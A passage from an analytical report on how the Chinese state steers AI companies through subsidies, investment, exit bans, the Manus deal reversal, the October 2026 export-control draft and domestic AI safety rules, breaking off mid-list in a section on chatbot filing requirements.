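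These programmes matter to start-ups but hardly at all to platforms. Alibaba spent about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure in the year to September 2025, 600 times what Shenzhen handed out. Nye and Sun go too far when they speak of the state monopolising computing power, since Alibaba's cloud business alone had hundreds of thousands of chips. Capacity is also not scarce everywhere, as Wang reports that many of the data centres built since 2023 stood idle or ran at 20% to 30% of capacity.

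The size of the vouchers is also a poor guide to their effect. A company that already intended to build robots can take the money without changing its plans. Only companies that switched fields to qualify are evidence that the vouchers steered firms, and the published figures do not separate them from the rest.

Cities can also reward companies with leniency. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis on public roads before any national law settled who was liable for accidents, and Baidu had more than 400 of them there by 2024. Shenzhen let Meituan test drone deliveries from 2021, two years before the national aviation regulator approved them. Also in 2021, SAMR fined Meituan for how it treated restaurants. The company could therefore see which of its businesses officials wanted to grow.

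The party judges local officials partly on growth and on progress in favoured technologies, so cities compete to offer AI companies generous support. National priorities reach firms through this competition, often without any contact between the firm and Beijing.

### The "proactive alignment" thesis

In a March 2026 article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, Nye and Sun combine these levers into one account. They call the result "proactive alignment", meaning that firms match their business to state goals before anyone tells them to. The term has nothing to do with aligning AI models. In their view, the older platforms changed course after the state punished them, while newer AI firms were "policy-native" because their founders designed their funding, hardware and products to fit state goals from the start.

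Alibaba is their main example of an older platform. They interpret its large AI spending plan of February 2025 as a response to Xi's symposium a week earlier, and say that state bodies and state-linked companies account for much of the demand that followed. Their examples of newer firms are DeepSeek and Zhipu.

If they are right, the state no longer needs many crackdowns, because firms police themselves. They also warn that companies may waste capital seeking official favour, and note that theorists close to the state have warned of this too.

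### DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades shares by algorithm. By 2021 High-Flyer managed more than 100 billion yuan ($14 billion). Many small investors blamed algorithmic traders for their losses, and regulators had begun to look more closely at the industry. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would concentrate its resources on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. One executive added that AGI was not for trading stocks. In February 2024 the stock exchanges publicly censured another leading algorithmic fund, Lingjun, and suspended its account.

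Nye and Sun suggest that High-Flyer saw trouble coming and acquired a politically safer identity. That is possible, but High-Flyer may simply have been doing what many other companies were doing. Its announcement came less than five months after ChatGPT's release, when companies all over China were starting to build language models. By the middle of 2023 there were at least 130 of these models, according to Wang, and most of their developers had no hedge fund to distance themselves from.

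The chip purchases are clearer evidence against a political explanation. High-Flyer spent 200 million yuan on computing in 2019 and another 1 billion in 2021, and ended up with roughly 10,000 advanced chips. The first purchase came before regulators halted Ant's listing, so fear of the crackdown cannot have caused it. Both purchases came before the American export controls of October 2022. Nye and Sun credit the founder, Liang Wenfeng, with anticipating a shortage. But High-Flyer traded by machine learning and could use the chips immediately, and Liang was ambitious and had another use for them.

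DeepSeek funded its early work with High-Flyer's trading profits and took no foreign venture capital. This suited Beijing, which wants AI that foreigners cannot influence. It also let Liang avoid investors who might have pressed him for quick returns. Foreign funds were in any case leaving China by 2023.

DeepSeek closed its first external funding round in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of over $50 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Its founder, Liang, put in a controlling share himself, and the largest outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). The month before, he had repeatedly told investors that he was still pursuing AGI (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). This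 suggests that political safety was not his main concern, since he could have asked the state to invest first.

State investors came in a few months later. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that DeepSeek's second round, of nearly $16 billion, included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Registration records list the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom and an entity of the state-backed broker Citic Securities, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). China Mobile's indirect stake is roughly 1.3%, because it supplied about 7.7% of the money for a vehicle that owns 17.3% of the company. DeepSeek took private money first, whereas SCCEI found that the state typically invests in AI firms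 before private investors do.

DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. Nye and Sun think DeepSeek was anticipating state priorities, because the government's work report did not promise support for open-source AI until March 2026, more than a year after R1. But the order of events fits equally well with the government adopting the idea after DeepSeek succeeded with open models. Open release also helps a little-known lab, because developers who would never have paid for its models try them, improve them and make the lab better known.

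DeepSeek's choice of who got early access to its V4 model is better evidence for Nye and Sun's view. The company gave early access to Huawei and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon but not to their American rivals. Helping the Chinese companies made business sense, since many of DeepSeek's customers run models on those companies' chips. Excluding the American companies had no obvious benefit, because several chipmakers can prepare for the same model at once. The Chinese chipmakers may have needed the extra time more, since programmers everywhere already know how to run new models on Nvidia's chips. Even so, politics explains this decision better than it explains DeepSeek's other actions.

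### Zhipu and Huawei's chips

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, has gone further in using Chinese hardware. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which bars American suppliers from selling to it without a licence. Nye and Sun argue that Zhipu could have looked for temporary workarounds but chose to embed itself in the domestic chip industry. They cite two of its models as evidence, and primary documents support their account of one much better than of the other.

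The first model is GLM-Image, an image generator that Zhipu released on 14 January 2026. eWEEK's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip* (2026) repeats the company's claim that it trained the model entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training ran on Huawei's MindSpore software, whose developers published their own account, *智谱联合昇腾+昇思，开源首个自主创新算力底座训练的多模态SOTA模型* (2026) ("Zhipu, with Ascend and MindSpore, open-sources the first leading multimodal model trained on a home-grown computing base").

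The headline there makes the same claim, but the details are narrower. GLM-Image has an autoregressive part that plans the picture step by step and a diffusion decoder that fills in the detail. According to MindSpore, the whole process for the autoregressive part, from data preparation to large-scale training, ran on Huawei's servers. MindSpore does not specify this for the decoder, but it mentions a tool for steadying the training of diffusion models, which suggests that at least some of the decoder's training also ran on Huawei's chips. The claim of full training is therefore plausible, and the claim for the autoregressive part is well documented.

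The claim about GLM-5, Zhipu's large language model of February 2026, is much weaker. Nye and Sun write that Zhipu trained it entirely on 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips, citing the website NxCode. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report by Zhipu and Tsinghua University, describes adapting the model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Ascend. But its chapter on the subject is about running the finished model, with steps such as compressing it to fit on a single Huawei machine and serving users faster. The section on training infrastructure names no chipmaker.

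However, the GLM-5 team probably did some of its work on Nvidia chips. The team compared several versions of one operation used in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model improves through trial and error, and found that a version written in CUDA made training unstable. CUDA is Nvidia's programming platform and normally runs only on Nvidia's chips. The team also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro as examples of the stronger models that should be able to solve its training problems. Neither detail rules out large-scale training on Ascend, but both suggest that the company has not abandoned American tools.

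Choosing Huawei also means more engineering work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes an attempt to run two large models on a system of 16 Ascend chips. The engineers got both to work, but they had to make 12 changes to the source code, switch off several speed features and add software to handle recurring hardware faults. They concluded that the hardware was capable and that the main drawback was the engineering effort.

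Zhipu's use of Huawei's chips reflects American sanctions at least as much as the Chinese crackdown. Zhipu was on the Entity List and lacked free access to Nvidia's chips, so it had a strong reason to learn to use Huawei's whatever Beijing wanted. Politics would be a good explanation if a company with free access to Nvidia's chips had accepted the same drawbacks.

### Telling the explanations apart

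Nye and Sun end with their boldest claim, that following state goals has become the firms' main objective and "profit follows". Their evidence shows that the firms' conduct matches state goals, but it rarely shows which motive came first, because in most of their cases profit, sanctions or a founder's ambition would have led to the same decision. American cloud companies also made enormous investments in AI after 2022, without a state crackdown.

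Firms also influence the state. Baidu's Robin Li, a member of China's top political advisory body, used his seat in 2022 to call for rules that would speed up the use of self-driving cars, a field in which Baidu had invested heavily. Tencent's Pony Ma submitted more than 50 proposals as a member of the legislature. When companies help to write the priorities, their later conduct will fit those priorities even if they never change their plans. Cheng and Lim therefore describe the relationship as collaborative and not necessarily autocratic. That description may understate the state's power, since the state could halt a listing overnight during the campaign, but it rightly recognizes that firms do more than obey.

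Some observations would help to separate the motives.

| Observation | If state priorities lead | If profit or sanctions lead |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of chips by firms that can still buy Nvidia's | They train on Chinese chips anyway | They train on Nvidia's |
| Washington loosens its chip controls | Firms stay with Chinese chips | Firms return to Nvidia |
| Platforms that regulators punished and ones they spared | The punished ones move further towards state goals | Both move alike |
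| A profitable product that Beijing dislikes but has not banned | Firms drop it | Firms keep it |
| State goals change | Research changes soon afterwards | Research changes only if the market does |

Alibaba's capital spending fell short after Washington restricted Nvidia's sales to China, which suggests that the company still wanted American hardware. Like Alibaba, Baidu cut other research and bet on language models, although regulators had hardly touched it. This weakens the case that punishment caused the change, but Baidu had watched the campaign as closely as everyone else and may have been reacting to it.

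The fourth observation would be the most informative but is the hardest to make, because companies seldom announce products they have decided not to launch. Internal planning documents would show these decisions, and interviews with former product managers might too. Researchers could also run a survey experiment like the one Colonnelli and colleagues ran with fund managers. They could ask managers at AI firms to rate invented projects that differ in expected profit and in how much officials favour them, then compare answers from firms that regulators punished with answers from other firms.

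Fear of punishment probably matters most at the older platforms, which have the most to lose, while subsidies probably matter most at small start-ups. Fear explains much less about DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang, had bought his first chips before the campaign began. DeepSeek may become a better test of state influence now that state-owned companies hold shares in it. If it keeps spending on long-term research that brings its new investors little in the short run, Liang is still pursuing his own ambitions. If its work shifts towards the needs of state telecoms companies, the state will have gained influence by buying in after DeepSeek succeeded, which differs from the process Nye and Sun describe.

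## Controls on founders, deals and models leaving China

A company that does not want to follow state priorities can try to leave China. Most of the big internet platforms already had parent companies registered in places such as the Cayman Islands. As the Didi case showed, this gave them little protection in 2021, because their staff and customers were still in China. To leave fully, a company has to move its founders, core engineers and software rights abroad, and usually close its Chinese business.

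AI start-ups in China also face American limits on investment and chip sales, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there. A start-up that moves to Singapore and does no business in China can hope to avoid these restrictions, as well as Chinese regulators.

In 2025 and 2026 the Chinese state closed off much of this route. It restricted the travel of some founders and researchers, reversed a foreign takeover, tightened its rules on sending money and staff abroad, and proposed export controls on AI technology.

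### Manus

In March 2025 the start-up Manus presented what it described as the world's first general AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding on its own. Chinese state media and commentators celebrated it as the country's next DeepSeek, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a briefing by the American law firm O'Melveny. Manus came from Wuhan and Beijing but did not train its own model. Its software ran on Western models, according to Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026).

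Weeks later the American venture firm Benchmark led a funding round of about $75 million, which valued Manus at around $500 million. The US Treasury reportedly asked Benchmark whether the investment complied with the new American rules. In July 2025 Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off most of its staff there, and moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore, where it re-registered its parent company. Crellin writes that this let Manus avoid both American limits on investment in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on transferring intellectual property and capital abroad.

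Manus is a weak example of a company fleeing a crackdown. No Chinese regulator had publicly threatened it, and it depended on American money and Western models, which were both easier to get from Singapore. The American rules probably did at least as much as fear of Beijing to push it out.

Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, for a reported $2 billion or more, and promised that no Chinese ownership would remain. The deal closed the same month. In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March the Financial Times reported that officials had summoned two of Manus's founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country during the review, but no agency announced the bans.

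On 27 April 2026 the NDRC said in a one-sentence statement that it would "prohibit foreign investment in Manus in accordance with laws and ..." and required the parties to withdraw the acquisition. Meta replied that the purchase had complied fully with the law and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry".

Meta had already integrated Manus into its operations, so the two companies needed months to separate. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). The founders were then trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, about half of what Meta had reportedly paid (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and would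 delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December, to meet legal requirements in some jurisdictions (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). By 3 September, it was operating on its own under its original founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

The separation returned the company to its founders, but Meta's engineers had worked alongside Manus's for about five months, and a firewall could not remove what they had learned.

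### The legal ground

The NDRC cited no statute and gave no reasons for its order. O'Melveny's lawyers infer that it rests on the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures of 2021, because the office that issued it handles security reviews of foreign investment. The Measures cover direct and indirect foreign investment in defence and in other "important sectors", a broad term that officials now apply to AI. They let the NDRC call in a deal that nobody had notified, attach conditions to it or prohibit it. According to O'Melveny, Manus was the first case in which the NDRC used them to reverse a closed deal.

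O'Melveny's comparison of the available laws explains why the state probably chose the security review. The rules on technology exports and on sending data abroad could have exposed Manus to penalties, but they do not govern ownership, so they could not have forced Meta to give the company up. Antitrust law could have, since SAMR may review deals below the usual size thresholds. But unlike the security review, an antitrust case would have required evidence that the purchase harmed competition and a published, reasoned decision.

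The NDRC did not explain which of Manus's technologies mattered to national security, and the answer is not obvious because Manus had no model of its own. It also did not explain why the sale of a Singapore company to an American one counted as foreign investment in China. The order refers to the Manus "project" and not to any legal entity, which O'Melveny's lawyers read as a sign that officials looked past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it. Nobody outside the government knows whether Manus could have avoided the order by keeping its engineers in China, by asking for approval first, or only by refusing to sell.

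Governments elsewhere also reverse closed deals on security grounds. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, almost three years after ByteDance bought Musical.ly, which it merged into TikTok. ByteDance challenged that order in an American court and kept the business for years, whereas Meta complied with the Chinese order within about four months.

Meta complied even though courts in Singapore and California probably would not have enforced a Chinese order. It had at least two practical reasons. It earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese companies that advertise abroad on its apps. And if the reports of exit bans are right, two of the people it had paid for were in China and could not leave.

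### Exit bans and travel limits

An exit ban is an official order that bars a person from leaving the country, and the person may learn of it only when they try to leave. Exit bans are especially useful to the state in disputes over AI, because much of a young AI company's value is in what a few people know. The state can't easily take software back from a foreign buyer, but it can stop the people who would improve that software from leaving.

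The exit bans on Manus's founders may encourage other founders to leave China and stay away, which Beijing does not want. Xiao and Ji reportedly came to Beijing because officials asked them to, so a founder in Singapore who receives a similar summons has a good reason to refuse. Founders still in China have a reason to leave early and take their families.

Travel limits also reached employees who had no plans to sell anything. In March 2025, two months after R1 made DeepSeek famous, The Information reported that some of its employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding some of their passports. The company reportedly imposed these limits itself, and it is unclear how far officials had asked for them. Around the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting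 the United States. By mid-2026 the state had extended travel curbs to top AI staff at private firms, according to a headline that The Straits Times ran beside *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

All of these accounts rest on unnamed sources, and no published figure shows how many people the limits cover, so the effects can only be inferred. Researchers who can't travel miss conferences and informal talks with foreign colleagues, and a laboratory that keeps passports will find it harder to hire Chinese researchers back from abroad. But DeepSeek, which has kept its core team in China, still raised very large sums and released strong models in 2026. The limits probably harm recruitment more than work already under way, because the people they cover are already at the laboratories.

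### The overseas investment rules of June 2026

The security review that undid the Manus deal covers foreign investment in China. It did not stop the company from leaving the country in the summer of 2025, when a review would have been far less disruptive. In June 2026 the government issued rules that cover such moves.

China's new rules allow national security reviews of overseas investments and of transfers that may affect the country's interests, according to a summary by The Times of India. Earlier controls dealt mainly with goods and data, but the new rules also cover services, such as sending technical experts abroad or running training programmes there. They forbid companies from passing on restricted technology through training or through staff who work across borders. Joint ventures, licensing agreements and shared research projects may need additional approvals.

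A hypothetical start-up in Hangzhou opens a Singapore subsidiary, sends five engineers there for six months to train local staff, and later lets the subsidiary sign the contracts with foreign customers. Before June, its lawyers would have asked mainly whether it was exporting code or data. Now the training could also count as a transfer if what the engineers teach is restricted.

The date the rules took effect is less certain than their content. The Times of India gives 1 June, while a Reuters article in The Straits Times says the authorities issued them in early June. Both dates can be right only if the rules took effect on publication or almost immediately, which would have left companies little or no time to prepare.

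Analysts disagree about how much will change. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics thinks the rules mainly target Chinese companies and investors, to keep sensitive technology under Beijing's oversight. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects them to make Chinese AI expertise harder for Europe to obtain. James Zimmerman, who chairs the American Chamber of Commerce in China, considers it too early to speak of a major change in relations with Chinese partners. These are forecasts from the first weeks. Zimmerman's caution seems the best guide, since the rules give officials wide discretion and their first decisions will show how they use it.

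### The July talks

By early July officials were also discussing limits on the models themselves. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the Ministry of Commerce had met leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu), over the previous month, with NDRC officials also attending. The meetings covered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open, including unreleased ones.

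One of the sources told Reuters that officials also raised the possibility of making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal AI technology, and of restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. The scope was still under discussion, and the limits might apply only to future models. The strictest version could have resembled a system described in a summary of a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts, published in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would file a simple notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or restricted to use inside China.

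Two of Reuters' sources linked the talks to worries about Mythos, an Anthropic model built for cybersecurity work. Chinese authorities feared that the model could exploit software flaws and Washington might use it against China. In June the US government had itself ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its most advanced models.

### The October draft

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November.

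Of the 40 technologies, 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted, depending partly on their use. The banned AI items include techniques for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code and, according to *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) from the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), large models trained on China's "core data". Chinese law treats core data, which concerns national security and the lifelines of the economy, as the most sensitive class of data. The ban would also cover high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The restricted list includes AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the design of AI chips that stack or closely pack several components.

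The ministry said in its published answers to reporters (2026) that, for most companies, how a model reaches foreign users would matter more than the lists.

| How the technology goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online access to a restricted model, through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
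| New open-source release of AI technology | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Joint research using foreign resources, or a company's own computing centre abroad | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model installed locally abroad in other cases | Full licence |
| Banned technology | No export |

Under this draft, a hospital in Brazil, for example, could use a Chinese model on the restricted list online without a licence. If the developer published the weights, the hospital could also download them, because the developer would receive an automatic licence for the release. But the developer would need a full licence to install a private copy of an unpublished version on the hospital's servers. It would therefore be easier for a Chinese company to publish a strong model than to sell a private copy to one foreign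 customer.

The draft is far milder on open release than the ideas discussed over the summer. In May, the legal experts proposed barring the public release of the most sensitive frontier models, and the July talks also covered limits on open models. The ministry told reporters it had consulted major companies before publishing the draft, so they may have persuaded officials to drop the stricter limits. Officials may also have concluded that open models are China's best route to influence abroad. The sources do not show which mattered more, and officials could still tighten the rules by adding conditions to the automatic licence.

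*China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, describes the draft as aimed at top-ranked foundation models. The models covered would therefore change as the technology advances. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, so a company's newest model would face the strictest treatment and its older ones would gradually become free to export.

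### Registration by DeepSeek and MiniMax

One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. Anyone exporting a listed technology must first register on a ministry website, even if the export is already under way. Companies decide for themselves whether the requirement covers them. Those registering must state the parties, the destination country, the technology's intended use and the value of the deal.

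Registration is compulsory when a company transfers ownership of technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The third case closely matches what happened with Manus. If the requirement had existed in 2025, a company with listed technology in China would have had to tell the ministry before a foreign buyer took control, and officials would not have needed to undo the purchase afterwards. Manus might still have argued that its technology was no longer in China, because it had already moved its staff and headquarters.

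On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and for licensing their models abroad. "AI companies can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual," the account wrote, in the translation quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). MiniMax's registration covers some of its recent models and some unreleased ones, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* ("DeepSeek and MiniMax complete registration to take AI models abroad") (财联社, 2026).

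Some coverage, such as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), described the registrations as approval, though that article also noted that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. Under the announcement, companies only submit information before export, and it describes no decision that they must wait for. Two well-known companies completed the form within a week, which shows that the website works but is little evidence of how the ministry will treat applications for full licences, which it could refuse.

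### Beijing's reasons

The ministry presented the revision as routine. It told reporters that it had adjusted the catalogue several times since 2001 and that the changes target no particular country. It also argued that every major economy already controls exports of such technologies to some degree. It justified the AI items mainly on safety grounds, saying that criminals or hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against power grids, defence companies or government systems, and that the controls would help keep AI "under human control". The ministry promised more generous treatment for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, and support for developing countries that want to develop their own AI.

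Cui Fan, a trade scholar at a Beijing university, justified the controls in more openly commercial terms to the state-run Global Times. He said the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and South Korea regularly control technology exports. He argued that some countries restrict China's research while pressing it to hand over technology, and that an up-to-date catalogue stops foreigners from "cherry-picking" its best work.

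The comparison with American policy is fair in several respects. Washington has also limited chip sales, investment and, briefly, foreigners' use of Anthropic's best models. Beijing's draft is milder than the limit on Anthropic's models because it would still let foreigners use restricted models online. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) is less consistent when it criticizes the United States. In a separate statement on American plans to investigate Chinese AI companies for distillation, it accused Washington of "politicizing and instrumentalising" trade and technology, but the same complaint could be made about the NDRC's unexplained order on Manus.

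The safety argument covers only part of the draft. A ban on exporting AI tools that write malicious code would plausibly reduce harm. But nobody can recall an open model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards, so a government mainly worried about misuse would scrutinize open releases most closely. The draft instead gives them an automatic licence. It requires full licences mostly where a foreign company would hold a private copy of valuable technology, and it also protects solar panel manufacturing, where China leads the world. This structure fits protecting an industrial lead better than preventing misuse, although the government may sincerely have both aims.

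### Effects on founders, funding and open models

Few effects have been measured so far. The NDRC reversed one deal worth about $2 billion, and the company has gone back to its founders. According to Reuters' sources, China also opened investigations in 2026 into whether other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. Nobody has published how many start-ups have moved, cancelled a move or come back.

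Most claims about founders are predictions. O'Melveny's lawyers expect the Manus order to discourage foreign deals for companies of Chinese origin wherever they are based, and they advise buyers to consider asking the NDRC for clearance in advance. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the order strongly indicates how China will treat future purchases of its deep-tech companies. Both predictions are plausible, but they came within days of the order, and law firms earn money from clients who worry about such risks.

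The order probably changes when founders leave China more than how many leave. Manus left after building its product and reputation in China, which now looks like the most dangerous sequence. Founders who expect to sell their company to an American one have a reason to start in Singapore or California, before there is any Chinese technology for officials to protect, while those who expect to serve Chinese customers have more reason to stay and take domestic money. If this is right, company records over the next few years should show more Chinese founders registering abroad at the start and fewer companies moving after their first success.

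The order removes one way for investors to get their money back. Suppose a fund thinks a start-up has a one-in-five chance of selling to a foreign buyer for $2 billion, and will otherwise list in Hong Kong at $1 billion. The start-up's expected value is $1.2 billion. If a foreign sale becomes impossible, the expected value falls to $1 billion, a loss of about 17%. For a company that was always going to list in Hong Kong, as MiniMax and Zhipu did in January 2026, the loss is close to zero.

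Total funding shows no sign of a shock. Chinese AI start-ups raised a record amount in the first half of 2026, which included both the Manus order and the June investment rules, and DeepSeek raised its two large rounds in the months after the order. But much of that money came from Chinese investors who had never relied on a sale to Meta. Any effect of the order would appear among the dollar funds, which had already been leaving for years.

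Open-weight releases have continued as well. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model near the frontier, in early November, almost three weeks after registration became compulsory. The controls did not stop this release, but Moonshot must have planned it long before October, so it doesn't prove that the controls have no effect.

The change may affect smaller developers differently. An unnamed founder who sells AI services to businesses abroad told 财联社 that companies like his had long had to guess at the legal limits, and so had held back in foreign markets. He expected the first registrations to give others a template to follow. An analyst at a Chinese brokerage made a similar prediction about foreign customers, many of whom had hesitated because of the legal risks of using Chinese models. Clear rules could help such firms if the licences arrive as quickly as the ministry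 has promised.

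## Whose goals China's AI safety rules serve

It is unclear whether the October export draft serves safety or industry, and the purpose of China's domestic AI rules is also unclear. Since 2022 the CAC and other agencies have issued five sets of rules on AI services, covering recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots, labels on AI-made content and AI companions.

The official wording of China's AI safety rules does not make clear whose goals they serve. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, as translators at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, point out in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), their English version of the national standard for chatbots. Official statements of purpose also tend to list several goals together. The rules on AI companions, for example, are meant to promote the healthy development of the industry, safeguard national security and the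 public interest, and protect people's rights, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

### Five questions to ask of a rule

A rule written mainly for safety should differ in its details from one written to help industry or to keep political control. Five questions reveal these differences.

| Question | If safety comes first | If industry comes first | If political control comes first |
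|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm do officials measure? | Injury, fraud, dependence, severe accidents | Costs to companies, slow adoption | Forbidden opinions and information |
| Who is exempt? | Low-risk uses | Uses that help growth or exports | Services that cannot influence the public |
| Who enforces the rule? | Technical or health experts | Economic ministries | Censors and police |
| What does a breach cost? | More as the injury grows | Little | Access to the public |
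| When does strictness change? | When evidence about the hazard changes | When growth or competition changes | When leaders feel more or less secure |

No single answer proves whose goals a rule serves. Police investigate fraud as well as dissent, and a government that cares about safety may still exempt research. The questions help most when several answers support the same conclusion.

### Feeds, deepfakes and labels

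The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, address real harms to consumers. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, may not use people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, and must offer a mode for minors that limits content and time, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) ("An overview of China's AI regulations"), a guide by the law firm Han Kun. Another article requires platforms that assign work to protect workers' pay and rest, which addresses the delivery riders' complaints.

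The same rules tell companies to "actively transmit positive energy", a party phrase for uplifting content. Singer and Sheehan consider that too vague to enforce, and note that the visible change was the button for switching off recommendations. But they also describe the worry behind the rules, that personalised feeds could replace the top stories chosen by the state. The duty to file an algorithm with the CAC reflects this worry, since it applies to algorithms with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", whatever their risk of injuring anyone.

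This duty created the algorithm registry, where companies describe what an algorithm does and submit an assessment of it. Until April 2023, 85% of new entries were algorithms that recommend, search or filter content, according to the Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. The number of generative algorithms then rose more than tenfold within a few batches of entries.

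The deep synthesis rules cover deepfakes and other synthetic media. Officials issued them on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, and they took effect the following January. They require labels and real-name registration, and the filing duty extends to companies that only supply the technology. Fraudsters can use cloned voices and faces, so the rules have a clear safety purpose. A convincing fake of an official also threatens the party's control of information, and the rules do not separate preventing fraud from protecting that control.

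The labelling rules of September 2025 go further, requiring AI-made content to carry a label that people can see and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Companies won a concession that lets a service give a user an unlabelled copy if the user accepts responsibility and the service keeps a record for six months.

The police cases show how the rules' two purposes mix. In June 2026 the Ministry of Public Security publicised a penalty for someone who had used AI to fake an interview with a police officer and attract customers, and police in Shanxi province publicised five cases of AI-made rumours, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (June 2026) ("AI Monthly"). The fake interview was clearly a deception, but "rumour" is a looser charge that can also cover true statements. In January 2020, for example, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading rumours after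 he correctly warned of a new virus.

The five sets of rules differ in who issued them and in the fines they set.

| Rules | In force from | Issued by | Largest fine in the rules themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | CAC and three other agencies | 100,000 yuan |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | CAC and two others | None |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | CAC, NDRC and five others | None |
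| Labelling | September 2025 | CAC and three others | None |
| AI companions | July 2026 | CAC, NDRC and three others | 200,000 yuan |

The CAC leads on all of the rules in the table. The fines are tiny compared with SAMR's 2021 penalty for Alibaba, which was about 90,000 times the largest figure in the table. Companies can face much bigger fines under the data and cybersecurity laws, but they have most reason to fear an order to suspend the service, a power that means the regulator rarely needs to fine them.

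### How a chatbot gets onto the register

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a separate filing, in addition to the algorithm registry. In practice, this includes any chatbot open to the public. The company assesses its own product and submits a report through the local office of the CAC. Once the national CAC completes the filing, it publishes the service's name, and the company must show users the model's name and filing number.

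A company that only connects its app to a model already on the list has an easier route. It registers with the local office, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

Officials call this a filing, but ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* raises the question of whether it is really a licence. For a chatbot it very nearly is, because the company cannot lawfully open the service until the filing is complete. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August.

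The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but its introduction ties it to filing, so a company that ignores it takes a large risk. The company first prepares its materials:

- a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly;
- at least 2,000 test questions designed to draw out harmful answers, updated monthly;
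- at least 500 questions that the chatbot must refuse;
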